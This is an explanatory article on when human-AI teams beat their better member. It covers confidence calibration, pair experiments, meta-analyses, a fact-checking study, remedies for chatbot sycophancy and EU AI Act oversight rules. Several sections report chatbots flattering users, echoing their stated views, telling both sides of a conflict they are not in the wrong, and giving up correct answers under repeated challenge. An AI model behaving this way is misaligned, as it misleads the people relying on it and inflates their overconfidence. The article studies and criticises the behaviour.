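The manager and her chatbot agreed, so they never had to choose between two answers. When the members of a human-AI team disagree, how they choose an answer largely determines whether the team does better than its members would alone.

### When can a team beat its better member?

Complementarity means a team does better than either member alone. For this to happen, the members have to make their mistakes on different cases, because neither can correct an error they share. When they disagree, the team also has to follow the member who is more likely to be right in that case.

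Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time, but always says she is 90% sure. An AI is right 80% of the time and says it is 80% sure. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 44% of questions, with the person right on 12% of all questions and the AI right on 32%. A team that follows its more confident member will always follow her, so it is right 60% of the time. If she instead said she was 60% sure, matching her accuracy, the team would always follow the AI and be right 80% of the time.

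This still isn't complementarity, because the AI could have reached 80% without her. Yet at least one of them is right in 92% of cases, since both are wrong in only 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. To gain from her knowledge, the team needs her confidence to vary from case to case. Suppose she is right on 90% of questions in her field, which make up a quarter of the total, and on 50% of the rest. Her overall accuracy is still 60%.

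| Her stated confidence | Whom the team follows | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | Always her | 60% |
| 60% on every question | Always the AI | 80% |
| 90% in her field, 50% elsewhere | Her in her field, the AI elsewhere | 82.5% |

Sycophancy lowers the highest accuracy any such team can reach. If the AI copies the person's answer half the time, both are wrong in 24% of cases, so the team can be right at most 76% of the time, even if it always picks the right answer when the two disagree. If the person is also overconfident, the team settles the remaining disagreements in her favour.

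### Experiments with pairs of people

The idea of following the more confident member comes from research on pairs of people. In a 2010 experiment by Bahrami, Olsen and Latham, described in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, each partner saw two brief displays of six striped patches and had to say which display contained a patch with slightly different contrast. If the partners disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer.

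Bahrami and colleagues found that partners with nearly equal eyesight did better together than the better partner did alone, even if nobody told them which answers were right. When their eyesight was very different, they did worse together than the better partner alone. The researchers explained both results with a model in which partners accurately tell each other how confident they are. According to Scientific American's *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, pairs who could not communicate their confidence did no better than their better member, and a partner who was poor at the task without knowing it made the team worse.

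Koriat (2012) showed that partners don't need to talk for their combined answers to be better. People worked alone, and he paired them afterward, taking the more confident answer in each case. When the two were about equally able, these answers were more accurate than the better member's own.

Following the more confident member of a pair fails on questions that most people get wrong. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse* (Koriat, 2015) found that confidence depended on how many other people gave the same answer, not on whether it was right. Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, and they may well be surer than those who correctly say Canberra. Chatbots may have the same weakness because they learn from what people write, so a person and a chatbot could share a common misconception and both be very sure of it.

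Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, compared the rule with the decisions of 29 real pairs of men who knew each other and did a similar visual task 256 times. The rule did better than the better member alone when the weaker one was more than about 60% as sensitive to contrast as his partner, and worse when he was less sensitive than that.

When partners differed in ability, their joint decisions were better than the rule's. They seem to have learned whose confidence to trust, because they more often followed the partner whose confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They could learn this from many trials and regular feedback, which the manager doesn't have.

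Working with another person can also raise people's confidence in a way that harms their decisions. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, the psychologist Julia Minson describes an experiment she ran with Jennifer Mueller, in which people who made judgments with a partner were more confident and took less input from others. She says this cancelled any advantage the pairs had over individuals. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* also cites a finding by Blanchard and colleagues that decision errors increased more in overconfident pairs than in well-calibrated ones. Some of the danger therefore exists without AI, although a human partner is less likely than an AI system to agree with whatever one says.

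### Teams with an overconfident AI

In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues tried the same rule with an AI as the partner. Twenty people decided how many resources to send to each city in a simulated pandemic and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. The AI also made a choice and reported its confidence, and the team adopted whichever choice had the higher confidence. Two versions of the AI made identical choices, but one reported confidence 10 points higher.

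Alone, people made the best choice about 60% of the time and the AI about 65%, while teams made it about 80% of the time. Teams did no worse with the overconfident AI, even though the rule should have favoured it too often. One possible reason is that people who worked with it gradually became more confident too, without choosing better. If both members become more confident by a similar amount, the rule still picks the same member in most cases. The AI was also slightly better than the people, so following it too often would lower accuracy only slightly. The experiment had only 20 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

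In a second experiment with 20 other people, some teams included an AI that imitated the first group's choices and confidence. People trusted this AI more than the original one, but these teams did worse than the imitating AI would have done alone. Nijjar and colleagues attribute this to the fact that both the people's confidence and the AI's were poor guides to the quality of their choices. People's confidence had been no better a guide in the first experiment, but the original AI's confidence did reflect the quality of its choices. That seems to have been enough for the team to gain.

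### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The effects in the table are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the team did better.

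| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI helped people on average, but the team did worse than its better member. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the teams. If a person and an AI are about equally good, chance determines which one scores higher in a given experiment, so using the higher score as the standard makes it a little too high. This could explain some of the average loss, but probably not the large losses in experiments where the AI was clearly better.

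The type of task mattered in the 2024 analysis. Teams did 0.27 standard deviations worse than their better member when people chose between fixed options, and 0.19 better when people created something, such as a text or an image, though this gain was not statistically significant by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has routine parts that people can hand to an AI, while in most of the decision tasks both the person and the AI worked out a complete answer.

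Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Teams performed 0.46 standard deviations better than their better member when that member was the person, and 0.54 worse when it was the AI. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on each. The last column of the table below is calculated from the accuracy figures and assumes independent errors.

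| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The pairs judging hotel reviews could have done much better than the AI, but they often chose the wrong answer when the person and the AI disagreed. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing whether to trust themselves or the AI. This fits the idea that poor calibration prevents complementarity, but they did not measure calibration. They also found that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, though some displays may have helped people and others misled them.

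The 2026 analysis is less reliable than its size suggests. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when unsuccessful small experiments go unpublished. Only 54 of the 451 experiments had also tested the AI alone, so the comparison with the better member uses a small and possibly unusual part of the evidence. Because the analysis included only peer-reviewed work, many of the experiments probably used older models. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern despite sharing almost no studies.

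Teams did better in the 2026 analysis when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in further experiments, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, it could be partly because dividing the work avoids some of the disagreements that overconfident people settle badly.

### Fact-checkers who trusted their own research too much

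The averages show that people often fail to make full use of a better AI, but they don't explain why. In-Mind's article *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people want to feel useful, underestimate how good AI is, and trust human judgment more than a machine's. People may also overestimate their own ability, which would also lead them to underuse the AI.

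Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tried to separate these explanations in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o, without internet access, had estimated the probability that each statement was true, and participants saw these estimates after the researchers had calibrated them. Participants could search the web before giving their own probability, and then learned whether the statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and could win more by reporting accurate probabilities.

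The participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but not on the same statements. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, the participants were right about 62% of the time, so they had useful information of their own. When the AI was fairly sure, putting the chance below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

In the second stage, the researchers compared several ways of dividing the work, using 2,000 new participants.

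| Who decided | Right |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's percentages | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's percentages | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when fairly sure, otherwise people without its percentages | 74.7% |
| The AI when fairly sure, otherwise people with its percentages | 74.9% |

The best arrangement gave the AI the statements it was fairly sure about and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's percentages on the remaining statements added almost nothing, because those percentages carry little information when the AI is uncertain. People and the AI complemented each other, but the gain came from dividing the statements between them rather than having both judge the same ones. A statistical rule that combined people's ratings with the AI's percentages reached 75.3%, so dividing the statements achieved nearly all of the available gain.

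#### Did they distrust the AI or overrate themselves?

Participants were clearly too sure of their final answers. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were true. To find the cause, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to their own information and to the AI's percentage. In simplified form,

log-odds of final belief = own weight × log-odds from own information + AI weight × log-odds from the AI

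The fact-checkers overruled the AI mostly because they overrated the information they had found themselves. They gave their own information a weight of 1.6 and the AI's percentage a weight of 0.8. Someone reasoning perfectly would give both a weight of 1, if the two sources are independent and neither answer is more likely at the start. Correcting the weight on their own information would have raised the fact-checkers' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight on the AI's percentage would have added only 0.1.

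This result is less certain than the comparison of the different arrangements. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister the analysis. They did not observe what a participant would have believed about the same statement without the AI, so they inferred it from how participants judged other statements without the AI's percentages. They also assumed that everyone combined information by the same rule.

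Professionals may instead trust AI too little. In an earlier study of radiologists, the weights were 0.87 for their own information and 0.26 for the AI, so they valued their own information about correctly but distrusted the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to judge their own abilities well but doubt outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice.

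#### Less work, but more confidence in it

The fact-checkers also did less research when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. So they relied on the AI to decide how much research to do, and then gave too much weight to what they found. The drop in effort did limited harm overall. The clearest effect was on statements the AI rated as probably false, where the fact-checkers' own information would have led to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

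Earlier experiments on film trivia and reasoning puzzles found that people followed an AI far too readily. This doesn't contradict the fact-checking results, because the situations were different. People who have no idea what colour a team's uniform was have no judgement of their own to overrate, and in the film experiment they were given a confident answer in words. The fact-checkers could look things up, saw a calibrated percentage, and got feedback after every statement. Whether someone defers too much or too little to an AI probably depends on how much they think they know.

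#### What happens with a better AI?

The better an AI is, the more accuracy people lose by giving it too little weight. Without testing anyone new, Agarwal and colleagues projected how their participants would do with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right about 86.4% of the time with web search. If people responded to its percentages as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be right only 83.0% of the time, worse than the AI alone. The best division of work would still give people 14% of the statements, but would raise accuracy to only 86.7%. When the researchers checked 20 of the AI's apparent errors, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

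### Do people accept only advice that agrees with them?

Suppose the manager, whose evidence warrants 70% confidence in her theory, consults an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time. The table shows her confidence before and after she hears his view, calculated with the fact-checkers' weights and the formula above.

| Weights | Before | He agrees | He disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoning | 70% | 90% | 37% |
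| Fact-checkers | 80% | 92% | 56% |
| Radiologists | 68% | 75% | 59% |

The figures are only illustrations, since the weights come from other tasks. If she reasoned perfectly, she would drop her theory when he disagreed. With the fact-checkers' weights, she starts out too sure, so his disagreement lowers her confidence but she still thinks the theory is more likely than not. If he agrees, she ends up slightly surer than she should be. She keeps her theory in both cases, so she may seem to accept only the advice she likes, although she gives his opinion the same weight each time.

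Selective acceptance in a stricter sense would mean that she gives advice more weight because it agrees with her. One reason to expect this is that people generally need less evidence to accept a hypothesis than to reject it, according to research cited by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach. But they noted in 2024 that only Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had studied the effect with advice from algorithms.

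Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's finding about ethnic stereotypes is direct evidence that people's decisions depend on whether advice fits their beliefs, but it doesn't show that people gave more weight to advice that fit. Someone who already thinks badly of a group will reach a negative decision more often after a negative score, even if she gives every score the same weight. The finding is also about stereotypes of groups, not how sure people were of a particular answer.

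In a study by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw the chatbots that challenged their political views as highly biased. They still became less certain after talking to these chatbots, so they did not simply ignore the disagreement.

A better test would record people's confidence before and after they saw an AI's answer, using an AI that was equally reliable whether or not it agreed with them. If the AI is right 80% of the time, its agreement should raise their log-odds by about 1.39, and its disagreement should lower them by the same amount. If people who started at 70% rose to 90% after agreement but fell only to 59% after disagreement, they would be giving disagreement about a third as much weight as agreement. The fact-checking experiment was not designed for this, because participants saw the AI's percentage before giving their own opinion.

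Whether the manager discounts disagreement or overrates her own evidence doesn't affect her immediate choice of diagnosis. In either case, an adviser can be useful without changing her mind. In the earlier example, a check costing $1,500 was worthwhile if she was less than 85% confident. With the fact-checkers' weights, she is 56% confident after the adviser disagrees, so she still believes her theory but has good reason to check it.

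## What reduces overconfidence in joint decisions?

A remedy can change how sure the AI sounds, how readily it agrees, or what the person does with its answer. Researchers have mostly tested remedies one at a time and in short exchanges. The results show whether a remedy weakens the AI's influence on the person or the person's influence on the AI, but not whether it would stop the two from reinforcing each other's overconfidence over many rounds.

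### Does it help to show how sure the AI is?

If the chatbot had told the manager that it was only 55% sure, she might have looked at her sales figures. Three experiments have results that seem to conflict on whether displaying confidence helps. In one, displayed confidence that matched the quality of the advice helped a lot. In another, accurate confidence labels made no difference, and in the third, people decided better when the AI exaggerated its confidence.

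In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw scripted advice presented as coming from an AI and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles and came with high, medium or low confidence. After the advice, accuracy rose by 20 points on the eight puzzles where confidence fitted the advice (high when right, low when wrong) and by 2 points on the seven where it was reversed (low when right, high when wrong).

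People clearly followed the AI's confidence labels. The paper's measure of automation bias, or accepting wrong advice, was about three times as high when the AI expressed high confidence (0.46) as when it expressed low confidence (0.14). Its measure of the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, was about eleven times as high with low confidence (5.96) as with high (0.53).

This is weaker evidence that calibrated scores improve decisions. Anyone who follows confident advice and ignores hesitant advice will do well on the first set of puzzles and badly on the second, because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether that strategy works. No participant used an AI that was well calibrated throughout, or one that showed no confidence labels. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

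*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) compared students who saw a program's confidence labels with students who didn't. The 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with the program recommending one of them. Its recommendations were right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw each recommendation labeled as "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). Although the labels were accurate, the two groups did equally well, accepting 88% to 89% of the right recommendations and rejecting 72% to 73% of the wrong ones.

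The students did use the labels. They rejected 74% of the program's wrong recommendations when it was less confident and 64% when it was more confident, but they also accepted slightly fewer of its right ones when it was less confident. This brought no benefit partly because there was little to gain. From the reported rates, students chose correctly on about 88% of the missions where the program was highly confident. Accepting every recommendation on those missions would have made them right on 90%, raising their overall accuracy by only about one point. They could also work out most answers without the program, since they got about 83% right on their own in practice missions.

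Showing the program's calculations helped more. Students who could see how it had scored each vehicle accepted 91% of its correct recommendations instead of 86%, and they decided faster. But they caught no more of its mistakes, even though the display contained the information they needed to find them.

In the third experiment, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, made an AI overconfident on purpose. People judged, for example, which period a painting came from, marked their answer on a scale, saw the AI's advice and could then move their mark. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants. It was roughly calibrated and more accurate than most individuals. For about half of the participants, the researchers raised the displayed confidence with a formula that amounts to

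displayed log-odds = a × real log-odds + b

where the log-odds are those of the recommended answer. If a is 1 and b is 0.54, an AI that is 70% sure appears 80% sure, and one that is 90% sure appears 94% sure. Even an AI with no idea would appear 63% sure. (The researchers fitted their own values to data on how people use advice.)

Accuracy was about 2 to 6 percentage points higher with exaggerated advice, according to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022). The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. In a repeat of two of the four tasks with British participants, exaggeration raised accuracy by 5.2 points.

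| | Fregosi and colleagues | Tatasciore and colleagues | Vodrahalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | About 26% right (in a pilot) | About 83% right (in practice) | 64% to 73% right |
| Advice | 50% right | 75% right | 78% to 90% right |
| Comparison | Labels that fitted the advice, or did not | Accurate labels, or none | Exaggerated confidence, or calibrated |
| Effect on accuracy | +20 points, or +2 | No difference | About 2 to 6 points better with exaggeration |

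The results are compatible because the experiments compared different things. In all three, people relied more on confident advice. This improves their answers if they would otherwise have ignored a better adviser. Vodrahalli's participants often did so; in the data behind the formula, people changed their response only about half of the time. Relying more on confident advice makes answers worse if the advice is wrong, and it may change little if people can already do the task well.

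Exaggerating the AI's confidence would not help the manager. Her chatbot agreed with her, so a more confident answer could only make her surer of the same diagnosis. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that exaggeration improved people's answers, but they did not report whether people's final confidence matched their accuracy, so overconfidence may also have grown. They acknowledge that their AI could mislead users, and they do not recommend the method for practical use. Their participants got no feedback, but over months of use, people might learn that the AI exaggerates and discount its advice.

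### Doubt expressed in words

Most chatbots answer in prose, so it often matters in practice whether hedged wording works. According to *Relying on the Unreliable*, people can rely too much on wrong answers when models fail to express uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues varied an answer's opening words from "I am sure" to "I am not sure" and found that hedging had a strong effect on readers.

The strong effect of expressed doubt is useful only if the chatbot expresses it when an answer is likely to be wrong. A chatbot that hedged every answer would make people reject good advice along with bad. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of a model's answers to its internal probability of being right, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

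Overconfidence also depends on how a system marks its uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on individual tokens, marks on the relations between parts of an answer, and a single rating for the whole output. Token marks made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. A rating for the whole output lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, which is closer to what an overconfident user needs. Marks on relations also lowered confidence, but people who saw them clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

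Links to sources carry a similar risk. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), earlier experiments found that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the support is weak. A link therefore helps the manager only if she opens it and it contains evidence about her shops.

### Making models less agreeable

The simplest remedy for sycophancy is to tell the model to stop. Bhalla and Gligorić added the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" to contested yes-or-no questions and told the models not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This reduced sycophancy in some models but made Llama 4 Scout more agreeable. The instruction was also least effective when users sounded certain, which is when they would need it most.

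A longer prompt worked much better. It contained ten worked examples, each with the same five steps:

1. Identify what the user suggests.
2. Consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Answer from general knowledge.
4. Answer while ignoring the user's assumption.
5. Weigh both possibilities and give a final answer.

The prompt reduced Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score from 1.40 to 0.02 for users who sounded certain. Without the prompt, the model answered yes about 25 times as often when the user leaned towards yes as when the user leaned towards no. With it, the user's leaning made almost no difference. The prompt worked less well on Gemma 3, which still answered yes more than twice as often for users who were certain of yes as for users who were certain of no. Claude Haiku 4.5 still leaned against confident users.

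A model could also reach a score of zero by ignoring everything users tell it. To rule this out, Bhalla and Gligorić gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicit evidence for or against a claim, and it still responded to the evidence. But the questions had no agreed answers, so the test cannot show that the models became more accurate. The prompt also makes each reply longer and more expensive. Because the prompt tells the model to set the user's opinion aside, the model could discard useful information when the user knows the subject, as the manager knows her shops.

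#### What happens when the user is right?

In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite 12,165 yes-or-no questions with known answers, taken from Chinese web searches. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". In some prompts the user stated a belief, right or wrong, and others added an instruction not to accommodate the user's view unless it was true. The table shows how often the models answered correctly with and without that instruction.

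| Model | User wrong: without → with | User right: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51.7% → 54.4% | 57.0% → 55.9% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 56.1% → 63.3% | 71.0% → 64.4% |
| DeepSeek | 47.4% → 47.3% | 48.1% → 44.8% |
| DeepSeek, with reasoning | 54.8% → 51.6% | 63.9% → 57.2% |
| Doubao | 42.1% → 37.8% | 52.7% → 42.5% |
| Doubao, with reasoning | 63.0% → 58.5% | 73.1% → 69.5% |

The instruction lowered accuracy in all six cases when the user was right, and raised it only in Qwen when the user was wrong. If users were right half the time, Qwen would gain less than one percentage point overall, and the other two models would lose about 2 to 7 points.

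The instruction made Qwen contradict correct users more often. With reasoning switched on, it gave them the wrong answer 31% of the time, up from 26% without the instruction. For DeepSeek and Doubao, the instruction mainly increased "uncertain" answers. With reasoning switched off, Doubao answered "uncertain" to 47% of correct users, up from 32%, while its wrong answers to them fell from 16% to 10%.

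Answering "uncertain" more often can be an improvement when mistakes are serious. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, DeepSeek without reasoning would score better with the instruction, whether the user was right or wrong, because the instruction reduced its wrong answers by more than its right ones. However, the comparison is flawed because only the prompt with the instruction explained when to answer "uncertain", for example when reliable information is lacking. Some of the extra uncertainty may come from that explanation rather than from resisting the user.

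A more detailed instruction did better on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told the model to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. A simulated user then repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. The model's final accuracy was 82% with this "objective" prompt and 60% with no special instructions. Its accuracy on ordinary knowledge questions was about the same either way. Because the simulated user always argued for an incorrect or alternative answer, a model that simply refused to change its answers would also have scored well.

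Naveed and Fain also presented the model with 1,591 personal conflicts, each from both sides. With no special instructions, the model told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 25% of cases. The objective prompt reduced this kind of flattery only modestly, to 19%.

#### What developers ask of their models

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. It ranks a confident wrong answer as worse than a hedged wrong answer or no answer. By default, models should express doubt in ordinary language and give percentages only when the user asks or when they would clearly be useful. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A model may acknowledge a user's view but should not change its position merely to agree.

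Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude sets similar aims. Claude should acknowledge its uncertainty and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should be tactful, but not flatter people, mislead them, or stay deliberately vague to avoid disagreement.

These documents describe what developers want, but the models do not always behave that way. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions agreed with 72% to 80% of users' stated views. A model that ignored those views would have agreed with about half. Its accuracy also fell under repeated challenge, which is harder to reconcile with the rule against changing position merely to agree.

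### Making people think before they accept an answer

Other remedies change how people use the AI rather than the AI itself. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept the AI's advice, for example by having them give their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer, or request it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing people explanations of the AI's advice.

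However, people liked the more effective cognitive forcing designs less, and trusted the system less when using them. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thought than to people who don't. If a company makes these designs optional, the users who need them most may therefore switch them off.

The easiest remedy is for people to write down their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. This gives them a record of how much the AI changed their judgment. But everyone in Li and colleagues' income experiment committed to an answer first, and their confidence still drifted towards the AI's. Vodrahalli's participants also answered first, and many then ignored advice that was better than their own judgment. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, people could see the AI's answer before forming their own, and they copied most of its mistakes. The tasks were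 too different for a firm comparison, but committing first may replace some excessive trust in the AI with excessive trust in oneself.

The manager can avoid part of this problem by keeping her written answer out of the chat. She still has a record of her opinion, but the chatbot can't see it and agree with it.

Another approach is to correct people's confidence in themselves. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports three studies of this. The first examined how the match between people's confidence and their correctness relates to whether they rely on an AI at the right times. The second compared three ways of improving that match: asking people to consider why they might be wrong, having them treat their answer as a bet, and showing them how well their past confidence had matched their results. The third tested this kind of correction in decisions made with an AI and found both benefits and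 limitations.

In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people overruled a better AI mainly because they overrated their own research. Showing them more about the AI would not have corrected this larger error. A record of how well their past confidence matched their accuracy could help, but it requires many similar questions with known answers. A radiologist could build one from her cases, while a manager may face only a few comparable decisions a year.

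Feedback helped in Li and colleagues' experiment, as did payments in the film experiments and warnings about sycophancy in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, but none solved the problem.

### Do people want an AI that disagrees with them?

Remedies that make a chatbot more accurate can make it less popular. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had the objective prompt, one had no special instructions, one was prompted to be mildly sycophantic, and one was prompted to be strongly sycophantic.

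On scales from 1 to 5, people rated the objective version about 0.8 points lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.6 points lower for satisfaction and 0.5 points lower for trust. Its average ratings were still around 3.7, above the middle of the scale. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of the three measures.

The objective version may also have lowered some people's confidence, as a remedy for overconfidence should. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with it, compared with 4% for the ordinary version. But it also fell in 10% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic version, which is hard to explain if disagreement caused the drops. The average change in confidence did not differ significantly between versions, and the overall test for drops in confidence narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

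Naveed and Fain call the difference between reliability and ratings the "accuracy-approval gap". They measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of opinion, so nobody in the study chose between a pleasant wrong answer and an unpleasant right one. The prompts changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked a cold manner rather than the disagreement itself. In that case, a warmer chatbot could stay accurate while losing little approval.

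In a second study, 198 people got feedback from one of the four versions on two emails they had written. People who used the objective version added the most text, about 15 words on average, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. For routine writing, users may see no benefit from a more critical assistant to offset the less pleasant experience. This gives developers a commercial reason to keep the more agreeable version, even when it is less reliable.

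### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, including many that employers use to select job applicants and that banks use to assess whether people can repay loans. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially when a system makes recommendations for people to act on.

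Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed AI suggestions lowered physicians' scores even after 20 hours of training in AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on how often overseers may accept wrong output, but it has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately. This is closer to an independent check, provided the second person doesn't defer to the first or to the system.

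These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 14 would not protect the manager even after these dates, because using a general chatbot to discuss falling sales is not a high-risk use.

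### A procedure for one important decision

The manager can combine several of these remedies without special software. Researchers have tested some of the steps below, but not the full procedure.

| Step | What she does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes down her diagnosis and her confidence, 70%, before opening the chat | Tested with people: answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, which reduced overreliance |
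| 2 | Decides at that point whether an independent check is worth its cost | Not tested |
| 3 | Asks the chatbot what could explain the fall in sales and what evidence would tell the causes apart, without giving her theory | Tested on models: neutral questions drew almost no sycophancy |
| 4 | Starts a new chat and asks for the best explanation if the price cut is not the main cause | A related prompt reduced sycophancy in most models, but researchers have not tested this version with users |
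| 5 | Compares sales in shops near the competitor with sales in the others | Not tested as part of such a procedure |
| 6 | Revises the 70% she wrote down, using only the new evidence | Not tested |
| 7 | Records later whether she was right | Tested with people: immediate feedback weakened the drift in confidence, but hers would come much later |

The second step matters because the chat may change her view of whether a check is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a $1,500 check was worth its price at 70% confidence but no longer seemed so after the chatbot raised her confidence to 90%. This also holds if comparing the shops gives the right answer only 90% of the time.

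In the third step, the chatbot might list price competition, a problem with online orders, a change in the season and a shortage of staff. It still has no figures for her shops, so she cannot tell from the list which cause is right. But she can check each one, and may find the broken checkout page she would otherwise have missed.

She compares the shops and finds that sales fell by about the same amount everywhere, which counts against the price cut as the cause. A check that is right 90% of the time divides her odds by nine, from 7:3 to 7:27, or a probability of about 21%. If she had started from the 90% she felt after the original chat, the same result would have left her at 50%, still undecided about the discount. At 21%, she holds off on the discount and tries to place an order on her phone.
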